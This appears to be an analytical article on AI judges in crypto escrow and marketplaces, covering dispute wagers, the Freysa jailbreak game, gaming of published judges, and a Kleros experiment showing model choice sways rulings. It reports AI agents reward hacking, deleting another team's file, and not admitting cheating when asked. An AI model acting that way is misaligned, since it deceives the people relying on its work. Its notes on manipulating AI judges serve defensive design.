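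In a separate test, ThoughtProof had three models check 100 prompts. The *ERC-8183* thread reports that they agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but split on 10 of 50 difficult ones. Claude was more lenient than the other two, which were almost equally strict. Under a unanimity rule, the stricter models would usually decide the disputed cases. The test was small, and ThoughtProof wrote the difficult prompts itself, so the 20% disagreement rate may not apply to real jobs.

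Agent Health Monitor, another evaluator in the thread, scores the provider's account on its finances and past behaviour instead of assessing the work. In April it rejected a test job because the account scored 58 out of 100, although the account was simply new. In a later test, another account with no history also scored 58, but this time the operator approved payment because the system had too little data to justify a rejection. The contract has no option for "I can't tell", and participants in the *ERC-8183* thread have discussed adding one.

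After the first of these tests, Demsys added a place for evaluators to describe their methods. This should help clients choose an evaluator, but it also helps providers tune their work to that evaluator's methods.

### Live contracts, small sums

ERC-8183 was still a draft in late November 2026, but several projects already use it. BNB Chain, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum, announced a live version in March in *BNBAgent SDK* (2026) and has since released it on its main network. Under the core standard, the provider loses the fee if the evaluator forgets to act. According to the *BNBAgent SDK* documentation, BNB Chain's version instead treats work as approved if nobody disputes it in time. A client who forgets to check the translation therefore pays for it. EtherWorld reports that disputes go to UMA.

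CardZero, a payment service for AI agents, has run its own version on the main network of Base, another blockchain, since April. In the May discussion, its developer advised users to keep less than 100 dollars in each account until outside experts had audited the code. CardZero's evaluator relies on a person's decision, a check of the data's format or an automated request to the provider's server, rather than a language model. Demsys was still using test money in May and planned to decide the scope of an audit by mid-July, according to the *ERC-8183* thread.

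These deployments show that the escrow works with real money. They are much weaker evidence that AI can judge the jobs well, because the AI rulings reported in the thread came from trials and test jobs. A November proposal described in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026) would instead send disputes about quality to human reviewers, starting with a small trial on a test network.

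### Betting on the appeal

Developers can add an appeal without changing the standard, because the evaluator can itself be a smart contract with its own procedure. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, analyses a dispute stage that could serve this purpose. For the 100-dollar translation, it would work like this:

1. A client who is unhappy with the work opens a dispute by putting up a wager.
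2. The provider either gives up, in which case the client gets back the 100 dollars and the wager, or puts up a wager of the same size.
3. If the provider fights, both submit evidence to an arbiter, which could be a person, a model or a panel like GenLayer's.
4. The winner gets the 100 dollars and their own wager back. The loser's wager pays the arbiter.

A party that doesn't respond in time loses. If the client never opens a dispute, the provider gets paid. But under ERC-8183, anyone can trigger a refund once the job's deadline has passed, so the deadline would have to leave time for the whole dispute. Otherwise, a client who expected to lose could stall and take the refund.

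The wager has to be large enough that a cheating provider gives up but small enough that an honest one fights. Let x be the amount in escrow, w the wager and g the arbiter's error rate. By the time of the dispute, the provider has already done the translation, so the time it took doesn't affect the choice of whether to fight.

An honest provider who fights a false complaint wins x with probability 1 − g and loses w with probability g. Fighting is worthwhile if

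*(1 − g)x − gw > 0*

A dishonest provider who fights a justified complaint wins only if the arbiter makes a mistake. Giving up is better if

*gx − (1 − g)w < 0*

Together these give the range of wagers that work:

*gx ÷ (1 − g) < w < (1 − g)x ÷ g*

| Error rate | Wagers that work for a 100-dollar job | Cost of choosing wrongly with a 100-dollar wager |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 to 900 dollars | 80 dollars |
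| 20% | 25 to 400 dollars | 60 dollars |
| 30% | 43 to 233 dollars | 40 dollars |
| 40% | 67 to 150 dollars | 20 dollars |
| 50% | none | 0 |

The last column, x(1 − 2g), shows how much an honest provider loses on average by giving up, or a dishonest one by fighting. Schwartzbach shows that a wager equal to the price gives this margin whenever the error rate is below 50%, so it is a good choice when nobody knows the arbiter's exact error rate, as is the case for most AI judges. At 50%, the arbiter is no better than a coin toss, and neither side gains by being honest.

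The client must also have no incentive to complain about good work. Schwartzbach's formula for this condition leaves out the value of the goods that a dishonest client still has after losing. Including that value gives the same minimum wager, gx ÷ (1 − g), so the mistake doesn't change the range.

Transaction fees reduce the margin. For a $5 job with a 10% error rate, the margin is $4, and a fee of $4 per step would wipe it out. The developer of AgentBond, a proposed extension with provider bonds and three reviewers for disputes, estimated in the forum thread that the five to seven transactions in a job cost $10 to $30 on Ethereum's main network. On cheaper networks they cost a few cents, so small jobs would have to run there.

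### When a cheat can raise the error rate

Schwartzbach assumes a fixed error rate that is the same for both sides. But a party that forges evidence or hides instructions for an AI arbiter can increase its own chance of winning a dispute it should lose.

Suppose the designer expects a 10% error rate and sets the wager at 30 dollars, well above the minimum of 11. A provider who delivered junk and fights the complaint would then lose 17 dollars on average. If forged evidence raises the provider's chance of winning to 40%, fighting earns 22 dollars on average instead:

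*0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30 = 22*

A wager of 100 dollars would still deter this provider, who would lose 20 dollars on average. But if the forgery works 60% of the time, the provider gains an average of 20 dollars with that wager, and the wager would have to exceed 150 dollars to make fighting unprofitable.

Raising the wager can solve this in theory. If false complaints by clients still succeed only 10% of the time, an honest provider will fight them with any wager below 900 dollars, so the designer could choose 200. But an honest client then has to trust that a cheating provider will give up. If the provider fights anyway, the client has a 60% chance of losing 300 dollars, the price plus the wager. The client's average loss is then 180 dollars, compared with 100 for not complaining.

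A larger wager doesn't help, even in theory, when the client is the one who cheats. Suppose the translation is good, but the client can forge a complaint that wins 60% of the time. An honest provider would fight only if the wager were below 67 dollars, but deterring the client would take a wager above 150 dollars, so no wager does both. With a 100-dollar wager, the provider loses 20 dollars on average by fighting, so it makes sense to give up and let the client keep the translation for free.

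The arbiter also has to be independent of the first evaluator. If a provider secretly controls both, the error rate in that provider's disputes is 100%, and appealing only loses the client more money.

### Who can afford the wager

If the arbiter's error rate is 10%, a client could dispute the translation with a wager of 12 dollars, but at 40% the client would need at least 67 dollars, or 100 for the best margin, on top of the 100 already in escrow. A provider who knows that the client has only 50 dollars left could then submit a worthless translation without risking a dispute. A less accurate arbiter therefore harms poorer clients both by ruling wrongly more often and by raising the wager they need to dispute the work.

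Schwartzbach considers a version in which the contract keeps both wagers after arbitration. This halves the recommended wager to 50 dollars, but it also halves the margin, and an honest provider who wins still loses the 50 dollars. Giving the loser's wager to the winner makes false claims more tempting, so the wager has to be larger. With a 40% error rate, it would have to be 300 dollars to give the same margin as 100 dollars in the basic version.

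A lack of money can also defeat an honest provider. Suppose a rich client buys ten translations for 100 dollars each and falsely disputes all of them, with a wager of 100 dollars on each dispute and an error rate of 10%. The provider has only 300 dollars, so it can fight three disputes and has to give up the other seven. The client loses an average of 80 dollars on each of the three but saves 700 dollars on the rest, for an average total gain of 460 dollars. Each wager is well within the range that should deter cheating, but that range only holds if the provider can afford to fight every dispute.

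## Freysa and pay-per-score schemes: optimising against the AI that pays

A party with more money than its opponent can win by fighting more disputes. It can also keep making submissions to an AI judge until one succeeds. In November 2024, a public game called Freysa invited people to try this for a prize. Other schemes have created a similar temptation by paying people or programs according to an automated score.

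### 482 messages for 47,000 dollars

Freysa was a language model that controlled a prize fund and had instructions not to give it away. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and the first person to persuade it to release the money would keep the whole fund. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's published code, a message cost 10 dollars at first, and the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a limit of 4,500 dollars. Bitcoinist reports that the fund started at 3,000 dollars and received 70% of every fee, while the developers took the other 30%. Players could read the code and the model's instructions.

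The 482nd message won. By then 195 people had taken part, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The fund held $47,316.05 and the last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The winner got the model to misinterpret the function that released the money.

If the fund grew as the rules said, players paid about $63,000 in total, so as a group they lost about $16,000. The rising price did little to discourage them, because the prize rose too. To break even, a player needed a 0.33% chance of success on the first message and a 0.95% chance on the last. Under the published rules, the break-even chance could not have gone much above 1.1%, however long the game lasted.

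The game was the first of several, and Alea Research calls it Act I. One defeat in 2024 is a poor guide to how current models would do. Better evidence comes from the security company Gray Swan, which pays people to find messages that make AI models break their rules. In a November 2026 contest described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, 482 independent attempts would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one success. The contest didn't test whether models would hand over money, so these rates may not apply exactly to games like Freysa.

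Freysa's players wrote to the model directly, whereas a seller would more likely hide a prompt injection in the submitted work. Gray Swan tests models against such hidden instructions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 94.3% success rate against Nemotron with 15 attempts, which presumably means that at least one of the 15 worked. If so, and if the attempts were independent, each had about a 17% chance of working.

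### Fifty tries at 2%

Suppose a marketplace pays 100 dollars for any submission that its AI judge accepts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad ones. An attempt is then worth 2 dollars on average, so trying pays whenever a try costs less than that. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success:

*1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64*

If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad submissions and a language model can write each submission for 10 cents, a cheat spends an average of 5 dollars per success. An operator who tested the judge on single submissions would report only the 2% error rate, but 64% of bad jobs could eventually get paid if cheats submit up to 50 times for each job.

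The calculation overstates the cheat's chance of success if the attempts aren't independent. A judge with no randomness will give the same file the same answer every time, and 50 rewordings of a bad study may all contain the flaw that the judge noticed in the first. But the calculation understates that chance if the cheat learns from each rejection.

Some people are also much better at this than others. In Gray Swan's figures for 26 models, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had even one success. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who made two hundred attempts would have succeeded at least once. Many participants may have made only a few attempts, but skill probably helps explain why most never succeeded. A judge that resists the average user may therefore still be easy for a few experts to manipulate.

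### Practising on a published judge

A fee of 5 dollars per submission would stop the blind attempts above, since each is worth only 2 dollars. The fee does much less if the marketplace has published its model and instructions, because a seller can then test 50 drafts before submitting, which might cost 50 cents in total, and pay the fee only once. If the judge is partly random, the seller can run the promising drafts ten times each and submit the one that passes every time. The seller would then spend less than 10 dollars, including the fee, to be nearly certain of receiving 100.

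Keeping the model secret makes practice harder, but honest sellers can no longer find out whether their work will pass, and nobody outside can check that the operator uses the same model for everyone. The secret may not last either, because every official ruling reveals something about the judge, and people who submit often will learn the most. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a cheat could also practise on a different model.

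Terminal-Bench is a public test of how well AI agents use a computer. An AI judge examines every successful run for signs of cheating, and participants can challenge its findings. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* promises to publish the judge so that participants can check their runs before uploading them. This should spare honest participants some false accusations, but it also lets dishonest ones find out whether the judge notices a particular cheat.

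### Kaito's rewards for posts

Kaito, a cryptocurrency company, ran a programme called Yaps that used software to score posts about crypto projects on X, formerly Twitter. High scorers could earn tokens. The industry calls such schemes InfoFi, short for "information finance".

A language model can write a post for a fraction of a cent, so even a tiny chance of a reward makes posting worthwhile. Spirkovski reports in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that bots produced 7.75 million crypto posts on 9 January 2026, about 13 times the earlier level, and links the jump to these rewards. The figure covers all crypto posts by bots, so it doesn't show how many of the bots earned anything from Kaito.

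On 15 January X banned apps that reward people for posting and cut off their access to its data. According to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026), X's head of product, Nikita Bier, complained of "AI slop & reply spam" and expected things to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore". The OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* (2026) reports that Kaito shut down its product, Yaps, and Cookie DAO closed a similar one. Kaito's token lost between 15% and 20% of its value, depending on when it was measured.

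Kaito had tried to keep spammers out. BitPinas' *X Bans InfoFi Apps That Paid Users to Post, Citing Spam Surge* reports that Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, pointed to eligibility thresholds and checks of users' blockchain accounts, and blamed rivals with hardly any barriers. Hu has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it may well be true. Either way, a threshold for joining makes it harder to get an account accepted, but once the account has qualified, its owner can still publish a thousand posts for almost nothing.

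X's users also suffered much of the harm from Kaito's scoring mistakes. They had to scroll past the spam but had no say in who got paid. A buyer who pays for a bad market study will complain, but nobody had bought any particular post. Kaito has since moved to Kaito Studio, a marketing platform that sorts creators into tiers and also covers YouTube and TikTok. If a person decides who enters each tier, flooding the system with posts should be much less profitable.

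### Shopping agents that didn't shop

Bittensor is a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency for AI work. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that the network had 128 specialised markets, called subnets, in March 2026. In each one, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Miners get 41% of the subnet's new tokens, in proportion to their scores, so the scoring method determines their income.

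The company ORO runs subnet 15, which pays for AI agents that can shop. A miner submits a program, and validators test it on requests such as finding a wireless speaker within a budget. Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that within weeks of the launch, the top programs scored over 90% without shopping at all. The test problems were public, so miners had stored the answers in their code. ORO began to scan submissions for stored answers, and miners began to disguise them.

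ORO then split the competition in two. Programs still qualify on public problems, but a daily race on hidden ones determines who earns the most. Stored answers are useless there. ORO also added an AI judge that read each program's record of its work and gave it a coefficient between 0.3 and 1.0, depending on how much genuine reasoning it found. The final score was

*score = share of problems solved × coefficient*

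A program that solved 90% of problems from stored answers and got the lowest coefficient would score 27%. A genuine agent that solved 55% and got a coefficient of 0.9 would score 49.5%.

ORO's *Changelog* reports that ORO dropped two judge models because of a scoring bias of 25 to 29 points, which made rankings depend on when a miner had submitted. A miner who noticed the pattern could have gained more by waiting for the lenient judge than by improving the program. ORO also began giving the judge verified logs of each program's actions, since a program's own account might include steps it never took.

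ORO used hidden problems and an AI judge but still didn't get the agents it wanted. TAO Daily's *How ORO Used Subnet Data to Train a Powerful Shopping Agent* describes a leading entry as 1,850 lines of ordinary code that used AI only to classify things. A top miner's system solved 77% of 75 problems set aside for testing, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A customer would probably be happy with that, and it seems unfair to call it cheating. But ORO was paying mostly for correct purchases, while it wanted examples of an AI making its own decisions so that it could train another model on them.

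Several later changes made luck and repeated attempts less useful. ORO lengthened the wait between submissions from 12 hours to 18, which reduces the number of tries in a month from 60 to 40. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a month falls from 70% to 55%. But the wait applies to each account, so someone who registers a second account gets another 40 tries. ORO also doubled the number of problems in a race to 60 and began to rank programs by their average score over three races. A program that solves 55% of problems in the long run will typically score about 6 percentage points above or below that in one race of 60 problems, but its average over three races will typically be within 4 points.

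The current rules rely less on an AI's opinion. According to ORO's *FAQ*, each task has its own automatic grader, which gives one point for a correct order or for correctly declining to buy, and zero for anything else. The top program received about 93% of the miners' tokens after one recent race. Paying the winner so much rewards real improvement, but it also makes successful cheating extremely lucrative.

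### Agents that cheat without being asked

ORO's miners cheated deliberately, but a seller who uses an AI agent may submit dishonest work without knowing it, because agents sometimes exploit a grader without being told to. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the check but violates the purpose of the task.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often models cheat in ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space on a shared system and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Buyers may see less cheating if real jobs offer fewer loopholes than these scenarios. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

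Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself. Its ranking for prompt injection, where Google's newest models are among the strongest, looks quite different from its ranking for cheating. A marketplace should therefore not choose a model as its judge just because the model does honest work, or choose one to do the work just because it resists prompt injection.

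The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating by every model checked during cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. When asked afterwards, the models didn't always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A contract would therefore gain very little by asking the seller's agent to certify its own honesty.

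Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% did. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not seen one.

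When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, compared with 33% of agents given no example, so the rejection may have cancelled most of the example's effect. But Vaid also found that most agents copied a cheat that was only labelled "rejected", which suggests that the label alone is not enough to stop copying. This matters for markets that publish submissions, such as ORO, which releases the top program's code at once and other programs' code after five days. Publishing the code helps people expose cheats but also lets everyone's agents read them.

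### Fees, hidden checks, audits and delays

Suppose a seller submits 50 bad reports to a marketplace that pays 100 dollars for each. Every report should rest on twenty interviews, but half of them are invented. The seller has practised on the published judge, so all 50 pass. The marketplace can add four kinds of defence:

- It charges 5 dollars per submission.
- It contacts two interviewees per report, chosen at random after submission, and refuses payment if either doesn't confirm the interview. About 5% of real interviewees don't reply.
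- A person audits one report in ten before payment, catches every bad one and wrongly fails 1% of good ones.
- The marketplace does the same audits but holds all the money until the end, and the seller forfeits everything if a single report fails.

| Defence | Cheat's average income from 50 bad reports | Honest seller's average loss on 50 good ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 dollars | 0 |
| Submission fee | 4,750 dollars | 250 dollars |
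| Hidden check | 1,069 dollars | 488 dollars |
| Random audit | 4,500 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Random audit with delayed payment | 26 dollars | 244 dollars |

The fee is nearly useless here because the seller has already tested attempts in private. It works better with a secret judge, and better still if it rises with every attempt at the same job. Freysa's price rose for everyone, along with the prize. An escrow contract could let a seller submit once for free and charge 3 dollars for a second try, which is more than a blind try is worth. Opening a new account wouldn't reset the price, because the contract counts attempts per job.

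Fees can also be higher for honest participants than for cheats. ORO's miners pay for the AI models their programs use, up to 2 dollars per qualifying run and 5 dollars per race run. A program that looks up stored answers hardly needs a model, so it is cheaper to run than an honest one.

The hidden check does much better, but it badly hurts honest sellers whose interviewees ignore the call. Letting the seller replace one silent interviewee would reduce that harm but also help the cheat a little. Hidden checks also become less effective with use. Schilbe notes that in an open network a problem is public as soon as validators have used it, so ORO has to keep finding new ones. Choosing at random from a large set partly avoids this, since a seller who knows that two interviewees will get a call still doesn't know which two.

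Another hidden check is to plant loopholes as traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in computer tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. A marketplace could do the same in a few test jobs. An agent that uses a planted loophole has shown that it can't be trusted, but one that avoids it may still use a loophole that nobody planted.

Auditing 10% of reports barely reduces a cheat's income on its own, because the other 90% go unchecked. If sellers also post a bond, it would have to exceed 900 dollars to make one bad report unprofitable. Auditing half of all reports would lower that threshold to 100 dollars. Few honest sellers would lock up 900 dollars to earn 100, and few marketplaces could afford to have people read half of the work.

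Holding the money makes the same audits far more effective, since the chance that none of the 50 reports is caught is about 0.5%. The seller can get around this by using 50 accounts, each risking only 100 dollars, so the marketplace needs to know who its sellers are. Honest sellers must wait for their money and face about a 5% risk of losing all of it to an auditor's mistake, so a second review before any forfeiture would be well worth paying for.

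For a time, ORO ran something close to a full audit, in which automated checks and human reviewers examined the code of every program that qualified for a race. ORO ended the review on 27 September 2026 and now relies on checks at submission, with automatic bans for stored answers. This is presumably cheaper and faster, but miners can learn what an automatic check rejects by submitting programs to it.

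Bittensor also has a blunter way to delay payment, which is to pause a whole subnet. *Dealing with Subnet Exploits* sets out the policy of Crucible Labs, which runs validators on many subnets. If somebody provides clear evidence of an exploit and the subnet's owner confirms it, the owner should close the subnet to new participants until the exploit is fixed. Nobody there earns anything in the meantime, including honest miners. The owner loses income too, which is a good reason to fix the problem quickly but also a reason to deny it exists. Crucible therefore says it will probably withdraw support from a subnet whose owner refuses to pause.

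## Ninety-nine claims at the Lemon exchange: the choice of model decides who wins

A company that writes a contract with an AI judge can look for a model that already tends to rule in its favour, whereas other people who want to exploit the judge usually have to find its weaknesses first. A 2026 experiment with real complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, suggests that a company could find such a model.

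### From a rejected complaint to a crowd jury

Lemon's customers first complain to its support staff. If the staff reject a claim, the customer can take it to Kleros, a dispute service whose jurors sign up online. When the scheme began in 2024, El Cronista reported that a claim had to be for a specific sum below 100 dollars, that the customer paid nothing, and that a ruling took 4 to 10 days. According to Kleros, Lemon promises to follow the ruling, but a customer who loses can still go to a small claims court. The ruling doesn't move money automatically, so Lemon has to make any payment itself.

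Jurors deposit tokens, and Kleros draws a panel from them at random, with larger deposits giving a better chance of selection. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023) notes that the draw can pick the same person more than once for a case, which gives that person extra votes. The option with the most votes wins, and the jurors who chose it share the fees and the deposits that the other jurors lose. Jurors therefore have the same reason as UMA's voters to follow the expected majority. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects that Kleros rewards jurors for predicting the result rather than for reaching a justified decision.

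Kleros also allows appeals to larger panels. According to *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a similar system on another blockchain, each appeal doubles the panel and adds one juror, so a panel of three would grow to seven and then 15. Critics worry that a rich party could keep appealing until it wins. Kleros replies that anyone can contribute to either side's appeal fees and earn a reward if that side wins.

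Kleros says a case often costs a few dozen dollars, which is a lot for a claim worth less than 100. Lemon may recover some of that through loyalty, since its own survey found that it kept 90% of users even when they lost their cases. But a language model could read the same case file for far less.

### Three wins or fourteen

Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean gave 99 of Lemon's cases to AI models and described the results in an article for Wolters Kluwer. The cases concerned unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Each model followed the same decision rules as the human jurors.

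| Model | Customer wins | Lemon wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 must have disagreed on at least 11 cases, and could have disagreed on as many as 17 if no customer won under both models. The human jurors' total was closer to Opus 4.7's than to ChatGPT's, so they must have ruled for at least nine customers.

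The two versions of Claude gave the same answer in 88 of the 99 cases, or 89%. Much of this agreement could be chance, because both versions ruled for Lemon most of the time. Two judges who picked 14 and 5 winning customers at random would agree in about 82% of cases. Of the 11 changes from the older version to the newer one, ten favoured Lemon and one favoured the customer, so only four of the 14 customers who won under the older version would have won under the newer one.

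Models sometimes change their answers when they read the same file again, but this is unlikely to explain the result. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so a split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen only about 1% of the time.

### Sixty dollars on a dormant card

In one of the changed cases, a charge of about 60 dollars from an online payment processor appeared on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The customer disputed the charge, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it.

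Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. It reasoned that, because the processor was a legitimate business, a data breach at another company was more likely than a failure by Lemon.

The two versions had the same facts and largely agreed about them, but they disagreed about the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. They also seem to have answered slightly different questions. If thieves stole the card details from another company, the customer would be due a refund under a rule that customers don't pay for charges they never authorised, but not under a rule that Lemon pays only for its own failures.

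A good argument for putting the burden of proof on Lemon in a case like this is that a customer can hardly prove that they did not make a payment, whereas Lemon should have a record of any identity check. If customers have the burden, Lemon also gains by withholding a record that would help the customer. The argument against this is that some customers will deny payments they made, and each of them would gain 60 dollars if the record were missing.

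The rules could specify which side has the burden of proof. A sentence requiring Lemon to refund a disputed card charge unless it can produce an authentication record would probably have led both versions to the same ruling.

Ast and colleagues found the stricter approach in all the changed cases, including the one decided for the customer. Opus 4.8 also interpreted ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour, whereas consumer law in many countries requires such terms to be interpreted against the company that wrote them.

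### Which model was right?

The experiment can't show which model was more accurate, because nobody independently determined the correct result in each case. Lemon's staff had rejected every claim before it reached Kleros. If they do their job well, few of these customers deserved to win, and ruling for three of them, as ChatGPT did, could be more accurate than ruling for 14, as Claude did.

The jurors' rulings are a weak standard too, since Kleros pays jurors to agree with each other. The article also compares only the totals, so Claude and the jurors could have ruled for a similar number of customers without choosing the same ones.

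All three authors hold positions at Kleros, which Ast founded. Kleros sells decisions by panels, so it benefits from a finding that single AI judges are unreliable, and the article recommends panels. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though not to doubt the counts. The authors have made their data available, so an independent lawyer could judge the 99 files without knowing how anyone had ruled.

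The sample is small and comes from one company. Kleros' *Enterprise* mentions just over 100 Lemon cases, so the 99 may include most of them and could describe Lemon's disputes quite well, but they are a poor guide to how the same models would rule on disputes over torn jackets or late translations. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that the choice of model can change who wins, but it tells us almost nothing about which model a fair-minded person should choose.

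### Clear law and hard cases

Other tests suggest that the best models differ less when the law gives a clear answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave eight models a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman had been severely injured in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between Nebraska law, which would give her $750,000 for pain and similar harm, and Kansas law, which would give her $250,000.

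GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law, as the experiment defined it, in every run. Other models did so in 50% to 92% of runs, and the human judges did so 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, even when the rule plainly required the law of the place where the accident happened. If a contract had named GPT-4.1 as adjudicator, half a million dollars could have gone to the wrong side in every such case.

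Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures were mistakes. One version of the case used a flexible standard that arguably allowed either answer, and the judges tended to avoid the limit on damages, perhaps because they found it unjust. In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), 12 of 14 tests with different models and settings produced rulings closer to those of law students, who stuck to precedent, than to those of professional judges. If newer models generally apply rules more strictly, the change from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 may be part of a wider trend, which would favour whoever writes the rules.

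Hard cases leave more room for irrelevant influences. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed and tested 20 combinations of model and settings as judges. AI advocates wrote arguments for both sides. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% with the weakest set-up, a version of GPT-5 nano. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the AI judge, even though each advocate argued both sides. A company that can afford a better AI advocate would therefore gain more under some AI judges than others.

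The choice of model can also determine whether an objection succeeds. When Suttle and Lillis showed models their own ruling and an argument against it, GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 6% to 11% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% to 88%. A right to ask the same judge to reconsider would rarely help the losing side under GPT-5.1, but under Claude Haiku 4.5 the losing side should almost always use it.

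The customer's writing style can also affect the decision. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI rewrite American complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and incomes. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about paying money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed the facts, but the inconsistency persisted among those that passed a check for such changes. The models responded far more strongly to changes in the facts than to style, and the average differences between social groups were at most half a percentage point, so this looks more like arbitrariness than discrimination.

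The test most similar to Lemon's, from China, used 6,000 real disputes between buyers and sellers, each decided by 17 volunteer jurors. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyberJurors*, found that single models matched the jury's verdict in 41% to 64% of cases. Sellers won 62.6% of the disputes, so a program that always ruled for the seller would have done about as well as the best model. At Lemon, too, a judge can agree with most past rulings just by favouring the side that usually wins.

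### Naming the judge in the small print

Suppose a company rejects 100,000 claims a year, worth 60 dollars each, and an AI judge then reviews them. At the rates in the Lemon experiment, the company would save about 545,000 dollars a year by naming Opus 4.8 in the contract instead of Opus 4.7, and about 667,000 by naming ChatGPT 5.5. It could find this out at very little cost by running a few hundred old cases through several models.

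The average customer would lose 5 to 7 dollars from the company's choice of model, which is too little to justify reading the clause, let alone testing the model it names. Trademark owners have a similar advantage when they choose a provider for a domain-name dispute, but they choose openly and have to rely on published win rates. A company can use its own files to test a model on the kinds of claim it expects.

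This can happen without bad intentions. The company might pick a model because it is cheap, notice that refunds have fallen, and see no reason to look further. Lemon's customers have some protection because they can refuse the process or go to court afterwards. A clause that took away the right to sue would make the choice of model matter much more.

If the contract specifies whichever version of a model is latest, an update can also change the outcome of a claim while the customer is waiting for a ruling. A company that knew the new version was stricter could gain by stalling. Naming an exact version prevents this only until the developer withdraws that version. Suttle and Lillis had to replace Gemini 3 Pro with its successor partway through their study for this reason.

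A contract could deal with this by fixing the model version on the day the customer files the claim and requiring a test before any change. The company would run the old and new versions on the same past cases and publish how many rulings changed in each direction. On Lemon's 99 cases, ten rulings would have changed in one direction and one in the other. Somebody other than the company should choose the cases, because the company could pick easy ones on which the versions agree.

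### Lists, disclosure and challenges

Ast and colleagues propose four remedies, all adapted from ordinary arbitration. An institution could keep a list of approved models with known characteristics. The parties would have to be told which model and version decided their case. They could object to a model whose known leaning creates a reasonable suspicion of imbalance. A panel of several models could replace the single judge.

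Disclosure is easy and makes the other remedies possible, but most customers would learn nothing from a version number. Publishing how often each model rules for customers on a standard set of claims would help more. Ideally, the company would also disclose which other models it had tested, since choosing the model most favourable to itself out of ten is more suspicious than using the only one it tried.

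An approved list would stop a company from using an obscure or specially trained model. However, all three models in the Lemon experiment might well qualify, and the company could still choose the one it liked best. Drawing a model from the list at random after the customer files a claim would remove that choice, but it would also make the result less predictable for both sides, which is a drawback if the models differ as much as these did.

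Challenges are harder to design because, as with domain-name panels, a lopsided win rate doesn't prove bias. A challenge based on a specific error, such as putting the burden of proof on the wrong party, would be easier to judge. Consumer groups would probably have to bring most challenges, since few people will spend a day on a $60 claim.

### Does a mixed panel average out the bias?

Ast and colleagues hope that a panel of models would cancel out individual leanings, but two strict models could outvote a lenient one. By their figures, customers won 14 of the 99 cases under Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 had decided the cases by majority vote, between four and seven customers would have won. The two Opus models agreed on four winners, and ChatGPT could have added at most three by siding with one of them.

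A panel therefore leans the way most of its members lean, so whoever selects the members can still influence the result. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. It would be fairer to let each side nominate one model and draw the third at random, provided a consumer group could nominate on the customer's behalf.

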